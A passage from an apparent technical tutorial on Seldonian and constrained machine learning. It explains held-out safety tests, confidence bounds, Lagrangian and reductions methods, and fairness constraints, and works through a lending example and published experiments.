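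Even 3,000 cases are often too few to get a good policy accepted. A policy whose true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no event in 3,000 cases. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A user who sets a limit of 0.1% and collects 3,000 cases therefore needs a policy about ten times safer than the limit for it to be likely to pass.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Safety-trained models give harmful outputs so rarely that plain sampling typically puts the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval at zero. Its method steers text generation towards harmful outputs and corrects for the steering, which yields a higher lower bound that is still rigorous. This bound can prove that a model exceeds a limit, but showing that the model stays within the limit requires an upper bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language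 Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, as a guide to deployment decisions. Such an estimate would need an upper bound with a known error rate before it could replace the 3,000 cases in a safety test.

### The proof

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. The program returns an unsafe policy only if the candidate passes, so that U ≤ 0, while its true g(θ) is above 0. Together these imply that U is below g(θ). Therefore

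Pr(the program returns θ, and g(θ) > 0) ≤ Pr(U < g(θ)) ≤ δ.

The last step depends on the split between candidate and held-out data. Given the candidate data, θ is a fixed policy, and the held-out records are fresh draws that had no influence on it, so the confidence bound fails with probability at most δ. Since this is true for every possible set of candidate data, it is also true on average over all of them. Returning "No Solution Found" cannot violate the guarantee, because that output counts as safe by definition.

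Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give essentially this proof for a method that fine-tunes language models. They assume normality because they use the t bound, but they point out that other valid bounds would work. In one line near the end of the proof, they state that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. That does not follow, because a bad search might produce an unsafe candidate every time. The error does not affect their theorem, which concerns what the program returns.

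### What the 5% refers to

When δ = 0.05, the proof shows that the program has at most a 5% chance of returning an unsafe policy, counted over all runs, including those that end in a refusal. A lender who receives a policy therefore cannot conclude from the proof that the policy is safe with 95% probability.

Suppose 2,000 lenders each draw their own records and use the same poor search. For 1,900 of them, the search proposes a candidate slightly above the limit, and 5% of these candidates, or 95, pass the test. The other 100 lenders get safe candidates, and 60% of those, or 60, pass. The program therefore returns 155 policies, of which 95, or 61%, are unsafe. Its guarantee still holds, because it returned an unsafe policy in 95 of 2,000 runs, or 4.75%, which is below the 5% allowed.

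In general, the share of unsafe policies among those returned is at most δ divided by the probability that the program returns a policy. If it returns one in 90% of runs, at most 5.6% of the returned policies are unsafe. In the example it returned one in fewer than 8% of runs, so the limit is about 65%. A single lender sees only one run and doesn't know how often the program returns a policy. The quality of the search therefore matters for safety as well as for profit. If the search proposed safe candidates nine times out of ten and the pass rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the returned policies would be unsafe.

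The example is also close to the worst case, because unsafe candidates pass 5% of the time only if they barely exceed the limit. If the 1,900 unsafe candidates had true rates of 12% and each lender tested on 800 applicants, at most one or two would be expected to pass. Unsafe policies that pass the test usually exceed the limit only slightly.

### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the program computes an upper bound for each and accepts the candidate only if every bound is at most 0. The chance of returning a policy that breaks any constraint is then at most the largest δ, whereas the Seldonian problem statement allows the error probabilities of separate constraints to add up. Suppose there are two constraints, each with δ = 0.05, and the candidate breaks the limit on wrongful refusals. It passes the test for that limit with probability at most 5%, and having to pass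 the other test as well cannot raise that probability. The same reasoning applies if it breaks the other constraint, or both.

To keep the difference between two groups within ε in either direction, Thomas and colleagues run one test that it is not above ε and another that it is not below −ε, and allow each an error probability of δ/2. The difference cannot be both above ε and below −ε, so allowing each test δ would be enough. Halving δ raises the number of cases that Hoeffding's inequality requires by about 23%.

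Extra constraints make refusals more common. If a safe policy has an 80% chance of passing each of five tests and the results are independent, it has a 33% chance of passing all five.

### How much data to hold out

The proof works for any split that the user chooses without looking at the held-out outcomes. Holding out more records narrows the margin but leaves fewer for the search. The table shows this trade-off for a lender with 1,000 records and a limit of 10%, using δ = 0.05 and the exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

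| Held out | Left for the search | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance of passing if the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 4.0% | 28% |
| 200 | 800 | 6.0% | 58% |
| 500 | 500 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 800 | 200 | 8.1% | 99% |

A policy with a true rate of 6% is much more likely to pass the test when the lender holds out 500 records instead of 200, but holding out another 300 helps little. Whether the lender can spare the records depends on the kind of policy it is searching for. Two hundred applicants may be enough to choose between a few levels of strictness, but they are far too few to train a neural network.

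The margin depends on the number of held-out cases, not their share of the data, which explains why published splits differ so much. Thomas and colleagues hold out 80% of the data for their regression algorithms. In one experiment with a language model, Chittepu and colleagues train on 72,000 examples and reserve 4,000, about 5%, for the safety test. For a yes/no harm with a limit of 10%, 4,000 cases bring the margin to about 0.8 percentage points. Another 36,000 would reduce it by only half a point more.

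### What a refusal costs

The test can reject a safe candidate. With 100 held-out applicants, a policy that wrongly refuses 6% of creditworthy applicants fails the test 72% of the time. If the lender then keeps an existing rule that wrongly refuses 15%, nine more of every hundred creditworthy applicants go without a loan than under the new policy. Lowering δ makes rejection more likely. With 200 held-out applicants, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the same policy's chance of passing from 58% to 34%.

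A limit can also cost profit. The moderate policy from the opening example, which earned £52 per applicant with 9% wrongful refusals, passes a test on 800 applicants only about 21% of the time. If the existing rule is the lenient one, which earned £30 per applicant, the lender loses £22 per applicant whenever the moderate policy fails the test. The lender would need roughly 7,400 held-out applicants to give the moderate policy a 90% chance of passing.

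After a refusal, the lender can gather more records and run the whole procedure again with a fresh held-out set. The chance that either of two such attempts produces an unsafe policy is at most 2δ. Testing more candidates on the old held-out set would bring back the selection bias that the split was meant to remove, unless the lender corrected for the number of attempts.

Thomas and colleagues reject the idea that having too little data justifies using a method without guarantees. But they mention a weaker standard, which reverses the burden of proof by letting the program return a policy unless the available data are enough to show with high confidence that it is unsafe. With 100 held-out applicants and 95% confidence, the lender could then adopt a policy that wrongly refused 15 of them, whereas the exact safety test allows at most 4.

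## Searching for a policy that is likely to pass

A lender whose candidate policies keep failing the held-out test never gets a new lending rule. A search that only maximised estimated profit would choose something like the strict policy from the opening example, which wrongly refuses 16% of applicants and would almost certainly fail a test with a 10% limit. Candidate selection, the step that chooses the policy to test, therefore has to predict whether a policy will pass.

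### Predicting the test result

*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the prediction for a test that uses the t bound. Suppose the lender has 200 candidate applicants, 800 held-out applicants and δ = 0.05. For each policy that comes up in the search, the program takes four steps:

1. It estimates the profit per applicant from the 200 candidate records.
2. It computes the average ḡ and the standard deviation s of the constraint values on the same records.
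3. It predicts the upper bound in the coming test as ḡ + t s / √800.
4. It discards the policy if the predicted bound is above 0.

The program picks the remaining policy with the highest estimated profit. The search must not use held-out outcomes, but it can use the number of held-out records, which determines the width of the margin. A policy that wrongly refuses 16 of the 200 applicants (8%) has a predicted margin of 1.6 percentage points. Its predicted upper bound is 9.6%, so the program keeps it. With 17 wrongful refusals, the bound would be 10.1% and the program would discard the policy.

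The prediction must also use the same formula as the test. If the lender tests with Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for 800 applicants is 4.3 points, and a policy passes only if it wrongly refuses at most 5.6% of them. A search that predicted the narrower t margin could propose a policy whose true rate of wrongful refusals is 8%, even though that policy has less than a 1% chance of passing.

### Widening the predicted margin

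The prediction is too optimistic when score and harm conflict. The lender's profit rises as the policy gets stricter, so the search ends close to the highest allowed rate of wrongful refusals. Among policies near that limit, it favours those whose rates happen to be low in the 200 candidate records.

Suppose this luck lowers the measured rate by one percentage point. That is a modest assumption, since picking the lower of two independent estimates, each from 200 applicants, would already produce a bias of about that size. A candidate with a rate of 8% in the candidate data then has a true rate of 9%. Under the t bound, a policy passes if it wrongfully refuses at most 67 of the 800 held-out applicants, and this candidate has about a 29% chance of passing.

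The tutorial's remedy, which it calls a hack, is to double the predicted margin:

ḡ + 2 t s / √800 ≤ 0.

The candidate may now have at most 14 wrongful refusals in 200, or 7%. If luck again lowers the observed rate by one point, the true rate is 8%, and the candidate's chance of passing rises to about 68%. The test still uses the ordinary margin, so doubling the margin in the search does not affect the safety guarantee.

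Chittepu and colleagues also widen the margin when they train language models, with an extra term for the small batch of responses available at each training step.

No theorem establishes that two is the right factor. In the lender's case, the doubled margin equals the ordinary 95% margin for a sample of 200, because 800 is four times 200. With an even split, it would be twice the ordinary margin. With Hoeffding's inequality, doubling would leave only policies that show a rate below 1.4%, which is far too strict.

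Widening also discards some good policies. A policy with a true wrongful refusal rate of 8% has a 68% chance of passing the test, but the search would usually reject it because nearly two thirds of samples of 200 would show more than 14 wrongful refusals. A larger candidate set reduces both the effect of luck and these mistaken rejections.

### Black-box search

The program now has to find a good policy among all possible settings of its parameters. Black-box search only needs a way to compute a value for any given setting:

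```
value(θ):
    for each constraint i:
        U_i = average of g_i on candidate data + 2 × predicted test margin
    if every U_i ≤ 0:
        return estimated score of θ
    otherwise:
        return floor − sum of the positive U_i

repeat until the time runs out:
    propose a batch of parameter settings θ
    compute value(θ) for each
    centre the next batch on the best settings
return the setting with the highest value
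```

The floor is a number below any possible score, so every policy predicted to fail ranks below every policy predicted to pass. Suppose no policy can lose more than £200 per applicant, and the rates in the candidate data match the true rates for the three policies from the opening example. The lenient policy's value is its profit, £30. The moderate policy has a wrongful refusal rate of 9%, and with the doubled margin its predicted bound is 12.3%, which is 2.3 points over the limit, so its value is −202.3. The strict policy's predicted bound is 10.3 points over the limit, so its value is −210.3.

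Subtracting the excess gives the search a direction. If all failing policies had the same value, nothing would steer a search that started among them towards a more lenient policy.

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is the usual method for proposing new settings. It draws a batch of settings from a normal distribution, ranks them by value and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have produced improvements. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, the lender does not have to set a penalty for each wrongful refusal.

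Black-box search can handle almost any constraint that a program can compute, including counts and ratios with no useful gradient. It may stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It also needs more evaluations as the number of parameters grows, so it is a poor fit for large neural networks.

### Lagrangian search

Lagrangian search goes back to the penalty from the opening example, but adjusts the price λ automatically. This price is the Lagrange multiplier. Writing U(θ) for the predicted upper bound, the program alternates two steps:

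```
λ = 0
repeat:
    policy step:      find θ that maximises score(θ) − λ × U(θ)
    multiplier step:  λ = max(0, λ + η × U(θ))
return the highest-scoring θ found with U(θ) ≤ 0
```

The Lagrange multiplier for the constraint rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy satisfies it with room to spare, but never below 0. The step size η controls how quickly the multiplier changes.

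The three lending policies show how this works. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the program has the true profits and refusal rates, so that it can use g instead of U, and let η be 2,000. The three middle columns give each policy's profit minus λ for each wrongful refusal.

| Round | λ | Strict | Moderate | Lenient | Chosen policy | g | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £60.0 | £52.0 | £30.0 | Strict | +0.06 | £120 |
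| 2 | £120 | £40.8 | £41.2 | £27.6 | Moderate | −0.01 | £100 |
| 3 | £100 | £44.0 | £43.0 | £28.0 | Strict | +0.06 | £220 |
| 4 | £220 | £24.8 | £32.2 | £25.6 | Moderate | −0.01 | £200 |

In round 1 the price of a wrongful refusal is £0, so the search selects the strict policy. This policy exceeds the limit by 6 points, which raises the price by 2,000 × 0.06 = £120. The search then selects the moderate policy, which is 1 point under the limit, so the price falls by £20 and the search selects the strict policy again.

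The price never settles. From round 4, the program selects the moderate policy six times in a row while the price falls from £220 to £100, then selects the strict policy once, and the cycle repeats. A smaller step size would shrink the swings but not end them. If the program returned the last policy it selected, it could return the strict one, so it has to keep a record of the best policy that met the constraint.

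Over a full cycle, the average rate of wrongful refusals is (6 × 9% + 16%) / 7, or exactly 10%. A lender who chose between the two policies at random for each applicant, with a one-in-seven chance of the strict one, would meet the limit and earn about £53.10 per applicant, compared with £52 from the moderate policy alone. If the lender could vary strictness continuously, and each further cut in wrongful refusals cost more profit than the last, the price could settle and the lender wouldn't need to choose at random.

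For a neural network, the policy step is usually a few gradient updates instead of a full search, which makes the method practical for very large models. Chittepu and colleagues use the method to find their candidate language model.

### The reductions approach

Many training methods stop at this point and return a policy without a final test. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents one such method for yes/no decisions under fairness constraints. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other sets the penalties for violating the constraints. Choosing the classifier reduces to ordinary classification with a different weight on each example, so any standard algorithm that accepts such weights can do it.

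Suppose the lender wants to grant loans to two groups at equal rates, and group A, which makes up 20% of applicants, gets too few. A wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. With a weight of 0.05 on the shortfall, their formula subtracts 0.20 from the penalty for granting a loan to a member of group A and adds 0.05 for everyone else. The most accurate classifier grants a loan if the chance of repayment is above 50%. The adjustments change this threshold to 40% for group A and 52.5% for everyone else. These thresholds assume that the classifier has group membership as an input. The method requires it only during training, and a classifier without it has to rely on related features.

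After each round, the program raises the penalty weights on the constraints that the latest classifier violated, using exponentiated gradient, which multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. It keeps the sum of the weights below a cap B. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing strategy, and it returns a random mixture of all the classifiers it found, like the mixture of strict and moderate lending policies.

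On unseen data, the guarantee is that with high probability each violation is at most

c + (1 + 2ν)/B + sampling error,

where c is the limit that the user wanted. The second term comes from stopping the game early and capping the prices. With B = 10 it is already about 10 percentage points. Getting it down to 1 point takes a cap of about 100, which multiplies the worst-case number of rounds by 100.

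The sampling error shrinks as each group gets more records, but it can be very large for small groups. Agarwal and colleagues loosen the limit during training because sampling error could otherwise rule out the best classifier that is truly fair. Seldonian candidate selection instead tightens the limit. For a group of 80 among 1,000 applicants, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem at 95% confidence requires loosening the limit by at least 53 percentage points, so it gives the lender no useful protection. Their experiments used allowances between 0.1 and 10 points, and disparities on test data usually fell considerably with little loss of accuracy.

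A random mixture can also give two identical applicants different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search as an alternative, which trains one classifier for each of a fixed set of constraint weights and lets the user choose a classifier. This works with two groups, but with four groups the grid has three dimensions for equal grant rates and six for equal error rates. *FIFA* (2022) notes that grid search is more practical for large models, since the mixture requires storing every intermediate model.

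Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as granting a loan, refusing it or asking for more documents. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) also handles several fairness definitions at once and proves that the game still converges. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) designs a training loss that is minimised by the best classifier for any given set of penalty weights. However, convergence on the training data does not show that a particular classifier meets its limit on new people.

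### Setting the prices on separate data

A flexible model can satisfy a constraint on its training data by overfitting. The multiplier, which sets the penalty for violations, then stays low because the training data show no violation. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the data in two. The policy step uses the training part, and the multiplier step measures violations on a separate validation part. If a classifier meets the limit on the training part but breaks it on the validation part, the multiplier increases.

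The split also lets the policy step use a smooth substitute for the constraint. A count of wrongful refusals changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot use it. Cotter and colleagues train the policy on a smooth upper bound for the count but set the penalty weights using the count itself.

In the theoretical version, the algorithm picks penalty weights for the constraints from a finite grid, and each choice of weights leads to one classifier that depends only on the training data. The validation data therefore only help to choose among a limited number of classifiers, about 1,000 in the proof for one constraint and a precision of 0.01. With 500 validation applicants and 95% confidence, the true violation differs from the measured one by at most 10.3 percentage points. Hoeffding's margin for a single policy chosen in advance would be 5.5 points. The 10.3-point margin doesn't depend on the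 number of model parameters, but it grows to about 27 points with ten constraints.

To be sure of staying below 10%, the lender would have to train for a limit below zero, which is impossible. The proof also assumes either a training routine that always comes close to the best possible model or a strongly convex problem (roughly, one with a single, well-defined minimum). The simpler versions that Cotter and colleagues used in their experiments satisfy neither assumption and have no guarantee.

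They compared one of these versions with the same algorithm trained on the pooled data. The four tasks were predicting which communities have high crime, matching business listings, predicting incomes above $50,000 and predicting reoffending. The table gives averages over 100 runs on test data, and a positive violation means the classifier broke at least one limit.

| Data | Violation, pooled | Violation, separate | Error rate, pooled | Error rate, separate |
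|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult income | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS reoffending | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Using separate data clearly reduced violations on three of the four tasks, but it also increased errors. In simulations designed to encourage overfitting, the most complex networks benefited most. But violations remained above zero on average on three tasks, so the method alone did not reliably enforce the limits.

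The validation data influence the choice of policy through the prices, so a lender who also wanted a safety test would have to take both the training and validation data from the candidate data.

### What constrained-learning theory promises

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, asked whether constraints make learning harder in general. Their standard for success is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy scores within ε of the best policy that meets the limits and exceeds each average limit by at most ε. They prove that any class of policies that can be learned without constraints can also be learned with them. The number of records required from each relevant population is proportional to

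(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the flexibility of the class. For a linear rule with nine inputs, d is 10. The formula is the same as for learning without constraints, so constraints do not require a fundamentally larger sample.

The result is less helpful to a lender with only 1,000 records. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an ε of about 11 percentage points, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. Even a perfect search could then return a rule with 21% wrongful refusals when the limit is 10%. A held-out test gives a much tighter bound because it only has to cover one policy instead of every policy in the class.

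The first theorem also assumes that the program can solve the constrained problem on the training data, which is hard for neural networks. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore analyse the Lagrangian version, with the same multiplier step as in the lending example. They show that its solution still meets the limits to within ε, but its score can fall short by an additional fixed amount. More data do not remove this shortfall, which is larger when the limits are hard to meet or when the model approximates the ideal policy poorly.

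Chamon and Ribeiro's proof requires convex losses, a policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin, and a class of ideal policies in which any blend of two members is also a member. The lender's three separate policies do not meet the last condition, so their endless cycle does not contradict the theorem. For the step-by-step algorithm, they also assume that the policy step is nearly optimal in every round. Their convergence result bounds the final policy's penalised loss, but this bound does not by itself limit how far the policy exceeds a constraint. The convergence guarantee does not cover programs that alternate small updates to the policy and the penalty weights, as most practical programs do.

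Chamon and Ribeiro nevertheless report good results when they update the policy often and the multipliers less often. On the Adult income data, a small unconstrained network changed its prediction for about 8% of test cases when they reversed the person's recorded gender. After they imposed a constraint for every individual, with a separate multiplier for each constraint, the predictions stayed the same for more than 99% of the test set. Higher multipliers indicated that the constraint was harder to meet, and non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were overrepresented among the fifth with the highest values.

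*AL-CoLe* (2025) replaces the ordinary Lagrangian with an augmented one, which adds a charge for violations, usually proportional to their square. In the lending example, a charge of £5,000 times the squared excess would cost the strict policy £18 in round 1. The moderate policy would then score £52 against £42 and be chosen immediately. Its slack would keep λ at 0, so the cycle would never start. Any weight above about £2,200 has this effect, whereas the fixed penalty in the opening example worked only between £114 and £314. The range is wider because the added charge applies only to harm above the limit.

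With enough samples, the method's score can get arbitrarily close to the best permitted score, whereas Chamon and Ribeiro's bound leaves a fixed shortfall. This result assumes strong duality on the training data, meaning that suitable penalty weights give the same optimum as the constraints themselves, and that training averages are close to the true averages for all policies in the class at once. With a finite sample, the method may therefore still return a policy that slightly exceeds its limit.

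## Fairness constraints: definitions, bounds and experiments

The lender's 10% limit doesn't restrict how wrongful refusals are distributed among groups, so a lender who wants to treat groups fairly also needs constraint functions that compare the groups. Thomas and colleagues listed thirteen definitions of fairness in their 2019 paper and ran experiments with five.

### Five definitions as constraint functions

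Three rates, measured separately in groups A and B, are enough to write down all five:

- G is the share of a group's applicants who get a loan.
- N, the false negative rate, is the share of a group's creditworthy applicants whom the policy refuses.
- F, the false positive rate, is the share of a group's would-be defaulters who get a loan.

The table uses the tolerances that Thomas and colleagues chose for illustration. "Abs" means the size of a difference, whichever group is ahead.

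| Definition | Constraint function g |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 0.80 − the smaller of G(A)/G(B) and G(B)/G(A) |
| Demographic parity | abs(G(A) − G(B)) − 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | abs(N(A) − N(B)) − 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | abs(F(A) − F(B)) − 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | abs(N(A) − N(B)) + abs(F(A) − F(B)) − 0.35 |

The 0.80 comes from American employment law. In 1971, a Californian advisory committee proposed that an employer who hires 50% of its male applicants should hire at least 40% of its female applicants, and the US Supreme Court later applied the rule. Machine learning researchers call this ratio "disparate impact", a legal term with a broader meaning.

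Disparate impact and demographic parity use the same two rates but can disagree. If the lender grants loans to 10% of group A and 5% of group B, the gap is only 5 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.5. If the rates are 90% and 74%, the ratio of 0.82 is acceptable, but the gap of 16 percentage points is too large.

### Meeting one definition and breaking another

Suppose the lender's 1,000 trial applicants include 800 from group A, of whom 75% would repay, and 200 from group B, of whom 50% would repay. The lender compares two policies that treat group A identically. The equal-grant policy gives loans to the same share of each group, while the equal-error policy has the same error rates in both.

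| Applicants who get a loan | Group A, either policy | Group B, equal-grant | Group B, equal-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 540 of 600 | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Would default | 20 of 200 | 45 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The equal-grant policy satisfies disparate impact and demographic parity perfectly. It also satisfies equal opportunity, because it refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 5% in group B, a gap of 5 points. But it lends to 45% of the applicants who would default in group B and 10% of those in group A. That 35-point gap violates predictive equality, and the two gaps add up to 40 points, which violates equalized odds.

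The equal-error policy satisfies all three definitions based on errors. Its grant rates of 70% and 50% differ by 20 points and have a ratio of 0.71, so it fails the other two.

The conflict comes from the groups' different repayment rates. When N and F are the same in both groups, the gap in grant rates equals

(difference in repayment rates) × (1 − N − F),

which here is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. The gap disappears only if the groups repay equally often or if N + F = 1. In the latter case the policy lends to would-be defaulters as often as to everyone else, so its decisions carry no information about repayment.

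Because the constraints have tolerances, a compromise policy can satisfy all five. The lender could start from the equal-error policy and lend to 25 of group B's would-be defaulters instead of 10. This may not be a good idea, since it means making 15 more loans that will not be repaid.

### Building a bound from group rates

The safety test needs an upper bound on g, but the bounds described earlier apply to averages, and a ratio of two rates is not an average. Thomas and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for each group's rate and combine the intervals.

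Suppose the lender holds out 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the candidate policy would grant loans to 280 and 60 of them. With δ = 0.05, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It divides δ between the two rates, which leaves each interval a 2.5% chance of being wrong.
2. It computes the intervals. With the normal approximation, they are 64.9% to 75.1% for group A and 49.0% to 71.0% for group B.
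3. It finds the least favourable combination. The gap in grant rates could be as large as 75.1 − 49.0 = 26.1 points, and the ratio could be as low as 49.0 / 75.1 = 0.65.
4. It compares these values with the limits. The candidate fails both tests, although its observed gap of 10 points and ratio of 0.86 are within the limits.

If both intervals contain their true rates, the true gap and ratio cannot be worse than the values in step 3. The probability that at least one interval misses its true rate is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, so the guarantee holds. The same reasoning works for sums, products and maximums, so users can enter their own formulas. Equalized odds needs four rates, so each interval gets a quarter of δ and becomes about 11% wider.

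Combining intervals is cautious because it allows for both estimates being wrong in the worst directions at once. In the example, it adds 16 points to the observed gap, while a bound computed directly for the difference would add about 9. Pairing each member of group B with one member of group A, as Thomas and colleagues do for regression, would add about 11, because it leaves out 300 of group A's records. The lender can also avoid the ratio, since requiring B's grant rate to be at least 80% of A's is the same as requiring 0.8 × G(A) − G(B) to be at most 0, and that difference can be bounded directly too.

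### Why the smallest group decides how much data the test needs

With unlimited records from group A, the lender would know A's grant rate exactly, but B's interval would still extend 11 points below its estimate. The upper bound on the gap would be 21 points, and the candidate would still fail. To pass in that case, the lender would need about 480 held-out applicants from group B. If group A instead stays four times as large as group B, the lender needs about 1,040 from group B and 5,200 in total.

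The definitions based on errors use only part of each group. Half of the trial data contains 100 would-be defaulters from group A and 50 from group B. The compromise policy that met all five limits has a 15-point gap in false positive rates, but the upper bound on that gap, calculated from these 150 people, is about 35 points. The policy would therefore fail the test for predictive equality by a wide margin.

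Ratios are especially hard to bound when the policy rarely grants loans. Suppose groups A and B have the same grant rate and the lender knows A's exactly. To show that B's rate is at least 80% of A's, the lender needs about 54 applicants from group B if the rate is 70%, but nearly 2,400 if it is 5%. Splitting applicants further, by combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, makes every group smaller, and searching all such subgroups for a violation is also computationally hard.

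### Predicting students' grades

The best-known experiment with these methods used records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's grade-point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exams. They required the average prediction error (predicted minus actual GPA) for women to be within 0.05 of that for men, with δ = 0.05.

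They predicted each student's GPA with a model trained on all the other students. The table shows the gap between women's and men's average errors. A negative number means the model underpredicted women's GPAs relative to men's.

| Method | Gap in average error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Regression with a penalty, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
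| Regression with a penalty, weight 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 1 | 0.01 |

The constrained models were slightly less accurate overall, and Thomas and colleagues warn against the common misreading that these models predicted every student's grades better. A penalty with the right weight did almost as well on average, but the researchers estimated that its gap would exceed 0.05 more often than δ allows.

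The quasi-Seldonian program returned a model in all 43,303 runs. Any two training sets differed by only one student, so these runs provide little more evidence than one success on one large data set. The 95% confidence level also still depends on the t bound.

In the synthetic hiring problem from the opening, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap, the version that uses the t bound needed about 10,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The version that uses Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000.

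### Testing all five definitions

In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted only whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0. They ran 250 trials for each size of training set. In each trial, they drew a new training set from the records and measured unfairness on a larger set of other students. All the methods predicted from exam scores alone, without the student's sex.

They compared their own classifiers with standard ones and with two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn is the software for the reductions approach. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between group membership and the classifier's predictions, because disparate impact itself is hard to optimise.

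The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers violated their constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and every amount of data. The standard classifiers usually violated it, regardless of the amount of data. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each violated at least one definition. With small training sets, they often violated even the definitions they were designed to enforce, such as demographic parity for Fairlearn and disparate impact for Fairness Constraints.

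The comparison across all five definitions puts the rival methods at a greater disadvantage than is apparent, because Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact and Fairlearn was not designed for it. For three of the definitions, the researchers had Fairlearn enforce equalized odds as a substitute. They tried tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, the last of which imposes no limit because two rates cannot differ by more than 1. The rival methods' failures on small samples under the definitions they were designed for are fairer evidence, and one would expect such failures from methods that never test their results on held-out data.

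The low failure rates also have drawbacks. With little data, the Seldonian classifiers often returned no solution, which counts as a success for fairness, and some of the solutions they did return were less accurate. With enough data, they were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

### RobinHood: decisions with recorded outcomes

The students' grades were known regardless of what the classifier predicted, but ordinary lending records contain only the outcome of the action the lender took. Researchers call learning from such records an offline contextual bandit problem if each person gets a single action and the program cannot experiment further.

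Metevier, Giguere and colleagues extended the Seldonian approach to this setting in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019). Their algorithm, RobinHood, estimates rewards and group rates by importance sampling and combines confidence intervals as described above. It searches for a candidate policy with CMA-ES, then tests that policy on held-out records. Users can apply several fairness definitions at once or write their own. The paper proves the usual Seldonian guarantee for RobinHood.

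Metevier and colleagues applied RobinHood to an automated tutoring system in a user study, to loan approval with a German credit data set, and to predictions of reoffending with data from the news organisation ProPublica. They report that in all three cases RobinHood found fair policies that performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected to the word "fair". The reviewer thought the algorithm ensures that a model has certain statistical properties, and that fairness measures are only examples of these. The objection applies to every method in this section. A lender who passes a test for demographic parity has evidence only about grant rates. The test does not cover, for instance, what happens to the borrowers afterwards, which is the subject of *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022).

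That paper also requires consistency, which means that if a fair policy exists, the program must become increasingly likely to return one as the data grow. A program that always refuses to return a policy does not meet this requirement.

### A gradient method without a test

In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that RobinHood's black-box search is hard to apply to large data sets with many features, and that its high-probability guarantee can make the policy so cautious that it performs badly.

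Their own data illustrate the problem of scale. One task is to choose among 12 times for sending patients a reminder to collect a prescription, given 1,578 features per patient. Even a linear policy has about 19,000 parameters. CMA-ES tracks how each pair of parameters varies together, which would mean storing roughly 180 million numbers.

Guo and colleagues define unfairness as the gap between two groups' average rewards, such as the share of patients who collect their medicine. Their method, the group-constrained policy gradient (GC-PG), is a form of Lagrangian search with two multipliers, one for a gap in each direction. When the gap exceeds the limit, the next update gives more weight to the worse-off group's rewards and less to the better-off group's. GC-PG uses a doubly robust estimator to estimate rewards.

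The main comparison uses three public classification data sets, turned into bandit problems by revealing only whether the chosen label was right. The table shows results averaged over 30 runs for the case where the old policy chose actions at random. Each entry gives the average reward, with the gap between groups in brackets.

| Data, groups and limit | No constraint | RobinHood | GC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
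| Drug use, by education, 0.03 | 0.526 (0.086) | 0.137 (0.024) | 0.521 (0.033) |
| Drug use, by gender, 0.03 | 0.470 (0.081) | 0.123 (0.018) | 0.489 (0.046) |
| Student grades, by parents' education, 0.07 | 0.611 (0.138) | 0.507 (0.042) | 0.612 (0.049) |
| Adult income, by gender, 0.07 | 0.792 (0.165) | 0.757 (0.083) | 0.801 (0.061) |

For the income data, the paper describes the unconstrained gap of 0.165 as a gender gap in one place and a race gap in another, so the group label in the last row may be wrong.

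GC-PG kept nearly all of the reward and usually reduced the gap a great deal, but its average gap exceeded the limit in 6 of the 15 combinations of data, groups and old policy in Guo and colleagues' main comparison. This is consistent with their theorem, which shows that the search approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the policy, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow. The theorem does not bound the probability that the returned policy is unfair.

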